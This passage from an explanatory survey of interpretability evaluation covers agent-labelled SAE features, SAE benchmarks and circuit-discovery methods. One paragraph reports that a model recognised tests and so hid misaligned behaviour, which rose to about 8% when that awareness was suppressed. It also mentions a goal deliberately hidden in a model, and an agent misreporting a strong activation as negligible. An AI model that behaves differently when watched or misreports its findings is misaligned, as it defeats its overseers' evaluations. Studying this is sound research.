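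It is less clear how much the experiments add. Haklay and colleagues compared their Claude agent with published human analyses of six tasks. The agent often agreed with the experts, but so did a version of Claude that read a fixed set of results and answered in one go. Some of the human labels were doubtful. For example, one "previous-token head" usually attends to something else. Claude also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and could guess others from the wording of the task. The agent might therefore agree with the experts because it ran good experiments, remembered their analyses or made the same mistakes.

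Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, avoided comparing descriptions. They gave ten AI agents a concept, such as Portuguese text or cats, and asked them to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test sentences and saw which features responded. The benchmark then compared each agent's choice with a feature chosen by experts, using three measures:

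| Measure | Best agent | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| *Rank*: how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all other features | 75.4 | 100 (by definition) |
| *Activation*: how well it separates the concept from similar and unrelated texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| *Steering*: how much adding its direction makes the model express the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | 65.8 | 85.6 |

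(A different agent did best on each of the three measures. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had the best average.)

This test is harder than detection with random text because the similar texts included English sentences about Portuguese. Some of the agents' own experiments were just as careful. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tried "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The feature fired for those too, so the agent rejected it as a detector of the letters "cat".

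Agents sometimes designed a good experiment but misread the results. The same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature for Portuguese that had responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). Another agent, GLM-5.2, chose a feature for clinical symptoms that fired at 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed that activation as negligible in its report.

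The gap between agents and experts may be smaller than the averages suggest. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature (88.8 against 85.0), but it averaged only 64.2 against 95.0 because its rank score was 4. The rank score is 100 × 2e/(a + e), where e is the average rank of the experts' feature and a is that of the agent's. If the experts' feature always came first, an agent's feature with an average rank of 49 out of 131,072 would score only 4. Some of the experts' features also came from a public list of features used for steering, which gave them an advantage on the steering measure. Tan and colleagues did not have people search under the same conditions, so the benchmark does not show how an expert with the same tools and time would have done.

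### How much labour is left

Programs have largely removed the labour of producing a first explanation. Haklay and colleagues' agent makes about 14 tool calls per component, so examining all 131,072 features at that rate would take under two million calls. That is a lot of computing, but far less labour than the months spent on ten curve neurons.

The explanations need to be checked separately, because an agent can run the right experiment and report the wrong conclusion. If a person needed ten minutes to check each feature, the whole dictionary would take almost 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work. Checking a random sample of 400 would take less than two weeks. It would estimate the share of wrong explanations to within about five percentage points, but would not show which of the other 130,672 were wrong.

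## Choosing sparse autoencoders by their metrics

Researchers have to choose an SAE before they can explain its features. They can train one with thousands or millions of features, with a strong or weak penalty on using many at once, and in any of several designs. Each choice produces a different dictionary, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check it against. Researchers have mostly compared SAEs by two numbers that a program can compute without anyone inspecting the features.

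### What training rewards

An SAE has two halves. The *encoder* turns a list of the model's activations, x, into a longer list of feature activations, h, most of which should be zero. The *decoder* multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

W_E and W_D are grids of weights, and b_E and b_D are constants. Training adjusts all of them to reduce

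loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The second term is the *sparsity penalty*, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, an SAE with at least as many features as neurons could reconstruct everything by copying each neuron. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

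The penalty also makes reconstructions too small, an effect called *shrinkage*. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the only feature present has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A feature activation of 5 would reconstruct them exactly. But if λ is 1, a feature activation of f gives a loss of (5 − f)² + f, which is lowest when f is 4.5. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6), which is 10% too small.

One of the standard numbers is the average count of *features active per input*, also called L0. The other is *loss recovered*, which measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its original activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

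loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.42 and 5.0, the SAE recovers 1.58/2.0, or 79%. The result depends heavily on how badly the model does with zeros. If H₀ were 10, the same reconstruction would recover 94%.

A good SAE should recover a lot of the loss with few active features. Using fewer features usually means recovering less of the loss, so researchers plot the two against each other and count a new design as progress if it recovers more with the same number of active features.

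### Two SAEs with the same numbers

A made-up layer of four neurons shows what these numbers can fail to measure. Each text it processes is in French or German and about sport or music, and all four combinations are equally common. The table compares two SAEs whose constants are all zero.

| Text | Activations | Active features, first SAE | Active features, second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, sport | (1, 0, 1, 0) | French; sport | Always-on; French sport |
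| French, music | (1, 0, 0, 1) | French; music | Always-on; French music |
| German, sport | (0, 1, 1, 0) | German; sport | Always-on; German sport |
| German, music | (0, 1, 0, 1) | German; music | Always-on; German music |

In the first SAE, each feature's direction lies along a single neuron. In the second, the always-on feature has the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the French-sport feature has (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). These add up to (1, 0, 1, 0). The other combinations work the same way.

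Both SAEs reconstruct every text exactly, with two active features per text. Every active feature has an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty is also equal, and training does not favour either SAE. But the second SAE has no feature for French, and one of its features is active on every text. If the decoder's constant replaced that feature, the second SAE would need only one active feature per text and would score better on sparsity than the first.

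Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real SAEs in *Position*. Many sparse dictionaries can reach similar values of the training objective, so a low value does not show that an SAE has found the right one. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited features, which could keep a separate feature for every possible list of activations. It would reconstruct the activations perfectly with one active feature per input, but it would not explain them.

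*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that sparse autoencoders trained in the same way from different random starting weights share only about 30% of their features.

### Four features in detail and a blind rating

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the work that made SAEs popular, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used more than these two numbers. They trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and mostly studied one dictionary of 4,096 features. They looked for a single number to guide them but found none they trusted. One candidate, based on information theory, did not generally match how interpretable the features seemed. They instead used reconstruction error, counts of how often features fired, small test models with known features, and their own inspection.

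They closely studied four features, which responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and *base64*, a way of writing data as letters and digits. They chose these features because a simple program can recognise each kind of text, so they could check a feature on millions of tokens.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired. That share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples contained it.

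The group also trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for matching features.

| Feature | Correlation with the program | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Base64 looks the worst of the four in the first column, but the researchers attributed most of this to the program, which also accepted hexadecimal strings even though those have their own feature. In the DNA examples where the program and the feature disagreed, the feature was nearly always right, because the program rejected sequences containing spaces. The researchers found these faults by reading the examples behind the correlations.

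Four hand-picked features provide little evidence about the other 4,092, so Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons, using examples from every level of activation, not just the strongest. Each score was out of 14 and reflected his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the feature's activations and its effect on the model's output. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he could not even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

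That gap is too large for one rater's taste to explain. But the blinding may have been imperfect, because neurons fire much more often than SAE features, and an experienced rater could perhaps use that to tell them apart. The group had also set aside the 460 features, out of 4,096, that never or almost never fired.

An automated test of the features' effects was consistent with Jermyn's findings. Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and judged which tokens that feature or neuron should make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. But the usual explanation scores had a higher median for a transformer with shuffled weights than for the trained one, an early sign of the problem with random models described in the previous section.

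The SAE recovered 79% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues advised readers not to rely on this figure, partly because setting the whole layer to zero is a very poor baseline. A much larger dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

### The tanh penalty

Shrinkage seemed to be one reason why SAEs did not recover more of the loss. In the February 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues described an attempt to fix it with a different penalty:

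penalty = (A/B) × tanh(B × activation)

The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off. With A and B both set to 1, an activation of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the loss under either penalty, but an activation of 5 adds 5 under the usual penalty and only 1 under the new one. The new penalty barely increases between activations of 4.5 and 5, so it no longer shrinks strong activations.

The new SAEs did better on the standard metrics, with a better trade-off between active features and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But when the team looked at the features, it found them much harder to interpret. It traced the problem to features that fired too often, some on more than 10% of all tokens. Features in the 2023 dictionary had typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million.

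The team could not see this from the count of active features because that count is an average. If an average of 20 features are active per token, ten features that each fire on 10% of tokens account for only one of the 20. Counting how often each feature fires would have exposed the problem. The team already had a program for that, but no reason to distrust the two numbers that looked good.

Adjusting A and B over a wide range did not help, nor did several small changes to the SAE. The team could not explain the failure. The usual penalty may work by discouraging features that are often strongly active, but in the simplest version of that theory, a strong enough tanh penalty should also have eliminated the overactive features, and it did not. The team dropped the method. A month later, Anthropic published the essay in which Olah and Jermyn used the episode as a warning about summary statistics.

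The assessment of tanh later became less negative. In the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly tested two newer designs, Gated and TopK, that also reduce shrinkage. (A TopK SAE keeps only the K strongest features for each input.) Both designs improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but they also had more features that fired on over one token in a thousand. The standard SAE had 360 such features, and the others had between 2,855 and 8,076.

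This time a blind rating of 100 features found no discernible difference between the designs. With K at 100, dozens of features fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable, but the frequent features in a sparser SAE, with K at 20, did not look like a problem. Cunningham and Conerly concluded that the tanh features might not have been as bad as the team had thought, at least for large, very sparse dictionaries. They were guessing by analogy, since they did not retest tanh. They also left weak activations out of the rating, because these would have revealed the design, and 100 features are too few to detect a small difference. Still, the February inspection had covered only some of the possible settings, and conclusions drawn from inspecting features can be as hard to generalise as those drawn from metrics.

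### Eight measures in place of two

Researchers kept proposing new designs and mostly justified them by the same two metrics. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and compared them on eight measures to find out whether gains on those two metrics carried over to anything else.

| Measure | What a good SAE should make possible |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replacing the model's activations with little harm to its predictions |
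| Automated interpretability | Predicting from a description which texts activate a feature |
| Sparse probing | Recognising a concept, such as sentiment, from one or a few features |
| Feature absorption | Finding a general feature that fires in every case it should cover |
| RAVEL | Making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Removing knowledge of biology while keeping other knowledge |
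| Spurious correlation removal | Stopping a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Disabling the classifier for one profession without harming the others |

*Feature absorption* is a fault that the training objective encourages. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for "snake". Both should fire on "snake", but the SAE can activate one fewer feature if the snake feature also carries the information that the word starts with S. The general feature then fires on nearly every S word but misses a few for no apparent reason. This fault improves the SAE's score on the number of features active per input. Karvonen and colleagues extended an earlier measure of absorption after manual inspection found cases it had missed.

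The clearest mismatch involved Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries. At high sparsity, this design came fifth of the seven on the trade-off between active features and loss recovered, so a researcher who chose by this standard metric would have rejected it. Yet in the usual range of sparsity, it did best on five of the eight measures.

Dictionary size had a similar effect. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs also became worse at removing spurious correlations. One likely reason is that large dictionaries split a broad concept into many narrow features, so removing a few of them no longer removes the concept.

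Karvonen and colleagues warned against combining the eight measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also doubted that the measures capture everything a researcher learns from studying features by hand.

An SAE can score better than other SAEs and still do worse than a simpler method, as happens on several of SAEBench's own tasks. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others, compared ways of steering a model towards a chosen concept. Chanin reports that steering with SAE features worked less well than asking the model in the prompt. It also worked less well than steering with the *difference in means*, a direction found by subtracting the model's average activations on texts without a concept from its average on texts with it. Another 2025 study, by Subhash Kantamneni and others, found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary ones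 when data were scarce, labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. These tasks suit the simpler methods because someone already knows which concept to look for and has examples of it.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In December 2025 it explained why it now thought a good part of that work was misdirected. The team had hoped that SAEs would turn any set of activations into something a person could read. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it developed designs with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but learned little about whether this hope was realistic. Zero error would have been a great success, but nobody knew what to conclude from an error that had fallen but was still well above zero.

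The team said it had learned much more from *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier based on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also performed poorly on unlearning. However, they were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that represent whether a model knows anything about a person, or a goal that researchers had hidden in a model through training.

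In one of the team's examples, from Anthropic, standard tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Despite years of work on SAEs, their features were no better for this purpose than directions found by simpler methods.

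Olah and Jermyn and the DeepMind team all regretted following the same two metrics, but they drew different lessons. After the tanh episode, Olah and Jermyn became warier of summary statistics in general. The DeepMind team objected to these particular metrics because it could not connect them to any goal, and it wanted more measurement of a different kind.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. DeepMind's team warned that people can overfit to a proxy task too. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss real deception. The team also accepted curiosity-driven exploration, but advised researchers to limit it, often to about two weeks, and then check their insights on a task. It praised an Anthropic group led by Jack Lindsey that explores more freely and finds such tasks useful mainly at the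 end.

### Two replies

DeepMind's team had given up on *ambitious reverse engineering*, which means trying to understand a network almost completely. One reply is that major discoveries rarely begin with a measurable task. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have done worse science if they had pursued only work that promised results within ten years. On this view, researchers who always require a measurable task will make many small improvements and miss the large ones.

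The history of SAEs gives this reply some support. The uses that DeepMind's team valued most, such as uncovering a hidden goal, came from a method that researchers had developed to understand models in general. The team conceded that undirected research might produce the most important insights and wanted some people to continue it, but thought that too many researchers already preferred such work. Someone who rejects both the standard numbers and the tasks also still needs a way to notice when a line of research is failing, because six months of better reconstructions had felt like progress.

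Joshi and colleagues question the proxy tasks themselves, arguing that success on a task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on the task but fail at the real goal.

Suppose the task is to recognise French, and every example is either a French text about sport or a German text about music. A researcher picks one feature and calls a text French whenever that feature fires.

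| Feature | Correct on the original examples | Correct on French music and German sport |
|---|---|---|
| French | 100% | 100% |
| Sport | 100% | 0% |
| French sport | 100% | 50% |

All three features perform perfectly on the task, but only one detects French. More examples of the same kind would not help. The researcher needs data in which language and topic vary separately. Joshi and colleagues say that researchers should state such conditions in advance and check them. They treat the poor performance of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data as a failure of this sort, and as a reason to constrain and evaluate SAEs better instead of abandoning them.

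Their argument holds for any measure, including those DeepMind's team rejected, but it is less clear how much difference it makes in practice. The team already advised testing on different data and looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal. Language and topic are easy to separate because both have names, but nobody can list all the concepts that ought to vary separately in a large model. Joshi and colleagues accept that there are no true labels for a model's concepts, and that researchers can only tell explanations apart if the experiments available to them would give different results.

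### Testing the benchmarks

If the standard metrics are a poor guide, SAEBench's other measures must be reliable enough to replace them. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in May 2026 and found two unfit for use.

The audit began by scoring a single SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation in the scores came from the measure. Targeted probe perturbation gave an average score of 0.094 when removing 50 features, and two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, gave an average of 0.800, and a difference of only 0.008 would be enough.

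Chanin next tracked the scores during SAE training. With 500 features removed, the scores for both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

The last check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one, made by copying 4,096 of the true features. On spurious correlation removal at its standard setting of ten features, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones. With 50 features or more, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Sparse probing did much better, and its scores mostly rose with SAE quality. The check could not cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, because they need real language.

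These results weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because the two measures that failed are among the five on which they did best. They still did best on the other three, so some evidence of a mismatch with the standard metrics remains, but less than before.

Even the sounder measures were poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several measures a different variant scored best in each round. Only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by more than chance could easily explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error was the most consistent measure. This is awkward for critics of the standard metrics, but a measure can be consistent without being relevant. The tanh SAEs also had better numbers, and repeating the measurements would not have revealed what was wrong with their features.

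The audit's training experiments used only one language model, and its artificial features may not behave like real ones. Chanin expects that more datasets and more reliable classifiers would improve the benchmarks, as they did for sparse probing. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists the fidelity of proxies as an open problem in the field and treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research programmes with different goals.

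Someone choosing an SAE in late 2026 can therefore tell very different designs apart with some confidence, especially with the larger version of sparse probing. When two SAEs are variants of the same design, the difference between their scores on one run of the benchmark may be mostly due to the random seed.

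## Tracing circuits in language models by hand and by algorithm

Researchers trace circuits to learn how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which even a good dictionary of features would not explain. The Clarity team did this for curves and dog heads in InceptionV1. The most studied circuit in a language model is a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers found it by hand, and it later became a standard test for programs that search for circuits automatically.

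### The indirect-object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule that gives the right answer is to list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left.

They measured the model's performance by its *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit difference averaged 3.56. A difference that large makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

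To find the heads responsible, the group used *activation patching*, which replaces part of the model's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. The other prompt had the same template but three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", so it had no right answer. Their version, *path patching*, changes a head's signal only on its way to one chosen destination, which separates the head's direct influence from its influence through other heads.

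They started at the output and worked backwards:

1. They patched each head's direct path to the output. For heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head), this sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to "Mary". When the group fed them the model's internal representation of a name, that name was among the five likeliest outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
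2. They looked for whatever makes these heads attend to "Mary" and not "John", and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. With those four patched, the later heads paid more attention to the first "John".
3. They traced the input of those four heads to others that act at the second "John" and detect that the name has already appeared.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Role in the example |
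|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | Detect the repetition by another route, attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
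| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The last group was unexpected. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect that this comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backups.

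### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The group tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. Averaging keeps what is the same in every sentence, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes what varies, such as which name it is.

*Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model's output. Its logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original.

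A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one, a circuit with either copy will be perfectly faithful. To test *completeness*, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. It did when they removed random sets of heads or one whole group of heads at a time. But a search that chose heads one by one to maximize the gap found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something important, and it is hard to tell what from these sets because they mixed heads from several groups.

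*Minimality* means that every head matters in at least some situation. All 26 heads met this criterion, although some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The group also tried a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit was better, but removing random heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

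Under this explanation, the model relies on spotting a repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also left the multi-layer perceptrons unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they removed all of those after the first layer.

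### Removing connections automatically

Several groups had traced circuits by much the same routine: choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, choose which components to study, then patch until only the necessary ones are left. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with a program called ACDC. A researcher supplies prompts for the task, matching prompts without it, and a threshold. The program then does the following:

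1. Starting at the output, it takes one incoming connection and replaces the signal on it with the signal from the matching prompt.
2. It measures how far this moves the model's predictions from the original ones, using *KL divergence*, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ.
3. If the divergence rises by less than the threshold, the program removes the connection for good. Otherwise it keeps it.
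4. It repeats this for every other connection, working back towards the input.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. If cutting a connection raises the divergence to 0.12, the algorithm removes that connection because the increase is below the threshold. If cutting the next one would raise the divergence from 0.12 to 0.30, the algorithm keeps it. The order of testing can matter because when two connections carry the same information, the first one tested looks unnecessary, and after its removal the other looks essential.

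One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

Conmy and colleagues scored their program, ACDC, against circuits found by hand because nobody knows a trained model's true circuits. They counted how many of the hand-found connections ACDC recovered and how many others it wrongly included. They also warned that the hand-found circuits are an unreliable standard, since the people who found them had probably included some unnecessary connections and missed important ones. The completeness test had already shown that the indirect-object circuit was missing some heads, so this scoring would penalize a program for finding one of them.

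ACDC missed some heads that people had found. When set to maximize logit difference, it failed to recover the negative name movers, because removing them raises it. With KL divergence as the metric, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Wang and colleagues had noticed these heads because they looked at every large effect, including those in the wrong direction.

### Estimating the effect of every connection at once

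ACDC has to run the model again for each connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of all the connections from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each part of a network affects the result. For each connection,

estimated effect = (signal on the other prompt − signal on the original prompt) × gradient

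where the gradient is how much the score changes for a small change in the signal. The method keeps the connections with the largest estimates, whether positive or negative.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate. Suppose the score is the square of the signal, and the signal is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. The score falls from 4 to 0, a change of −4. But the gradient at 2 is 4, so the estimate is −2 × 4 = −8, twice the true effect. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were roughly double the measured effects and accounted for only 27% of the variation in them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also uses the rate at which the gradient changes. In the example, such a correction adds 4, which gives exactly −4.

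Despite these errors, attribution patching matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This is surprising because attribution patching only roughly approximates the measurements that ACDC makes. Perhaps it only has to rank the most important connections near the top, or perhaps the hand-found circuits are too imprecise to show which method is better. Syed and colleagues suggest using attribution patching to discard most of the connections and ACDC to test the rest. This combination did better on the documentation task than attribution patching alone.

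### Zeros, averages and values from another prompt

All these methods replace the signals outside a circuit, and the choice of replacement changes what the circuit has to do. For example, a head might output two numbers. The first is always 5 and indicates that a name comes next. The second is 2 if the name is Mary and −2 if it is John.

| Replacement | Head's output | Information left |
|---|---|---|
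| Zeros | (0, 0) | None |
| Average over many prompts | (5, 0) | A name comes next |
| Value from a prompt about John | (5, −2) | A name comes next, and it is John |

If activations are replaced with zeros, the rest of the circuit must compute that a name should come next and also select the right one. Replacing them with an average leaves only the selection of the name. Using values from another prompt makes that selection harder, because they add evidence for the wrong name that the rest of the circuit must overcome.

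Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit and found that its 87% score depended on several such choices. Using values from another prompt gave lower scores than using averages, and averaging over more sentences gave higher scores. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections, keeping track of the word positions in the original account, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it also fails to match the model's behaviour.

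A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 300%, which average 188%. In the real data, some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

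Miller and colleagues also found an error in how researchers had scored ACDC. Some of the tests used tiny models compiled from a known algorithm, so the correct circuit should be known. One of these models computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the connection's values with zeros destroys that information and makes the connection look essential, while replacing them with values from another prompt changes nothing and makes it look useless. The answer key was based on zeros, but the search had used values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, ACDC and two rival methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

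Each version of the circuit is correct for a different definition of the task, so a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement.

### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Faithfulness might still be good enough for choosing the better of two circuits, even if the score shifts with the method. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four discovery methods: ACDC, attribution patching, a refinement called EAP-IG, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. They ran each method 30 times on four tasks already studied by hand, including identifying indirect objects, and made all the circuits for a task the same size.

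They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using KL divergence and values from other prompts. They measured its behaviour on another 100 prompts, for most tasks by how often it gave the same answer as the full model. They called a pair of circuits *misranked* if the more faithful one scored worse on behaviour.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in behaviour when misranked |
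|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Faithfulness was often wrong but still a useful guide, since a score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of the pairs that differ. Most of the mistakes were small. A loss of one point amounts to one prompt in 100, and some of these reversals could be chance. Larger losses occurred among circuits that Geng and colleagues made by swapping connections in and out of the hand-found circuits, where 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs lost at least five points.

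With zeros as the replacement, faithfulness misranked 41% of the pairs from the four discovery methods. But the test of behaviour still used values from other prompts, so part of that 41% arises because different replacements give different results, as Miller and colleagues had described.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the components work. A circuit can then score well because the replacements happen to affect it little. To test this, the group chose 100 misranked pairs, some of them from small models built to contain a known circuit. Each reversal had appeared on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They then restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 sets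 of connections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring the inputs to about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that restoring them favours the better circuit, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close result. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues present the restoration as a diagnosis, not a new score, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute.

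Their measure of behaviour is also an aggregate. It averages over prompts, so two circuits can score the same while failing on different sentences. A circuit can also give the model's answers by a different mechanism. The measure counts only the final answer, which can rank circuits differently from faithfulness. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. Circuit A gives them 49% and 51%, and circuit B gives them 95% and 5%. A's KL divergence is about 0.001 and B's is 0.8, so A ranks higher on faithfulness. B ranks higher on behaviour because only B gives the same answer as the model. Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking, but A arguably imitates the model better.

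The hand-found circuit for completing Python documentation gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, which casts doubt on its use as a standard for judging circuits found by algorithm. The circuits from Edge-SP averaged 37%.

### Assumptions that the metrics leave untested

A circuit could pass all these tests and still not be what produces the behaviour. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, published an audit in May 2026 of what researchers take for granted when they move from a good score to a claim about causes. For activation patching they list three assumptions:

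- The circuit includes every route by which information affects the answer.
- Patching does not switch on a route that was inactive before.
- The metric captures the behaviour that the researchers want to explain.

The indirect-object circuit has trouble with the first two. The completeness test revealed missing parts, and when the name movers are removed, the backup heads take over. The negative name movers show the problem with the third, since a program that maximises the logit difference discards them.

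Lin and Liu read ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods. None had a section setting out such assumptions. Eight relied wholly or partly on a metric such as faithfulness to support a causal claim, without separating the metric from the claim. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

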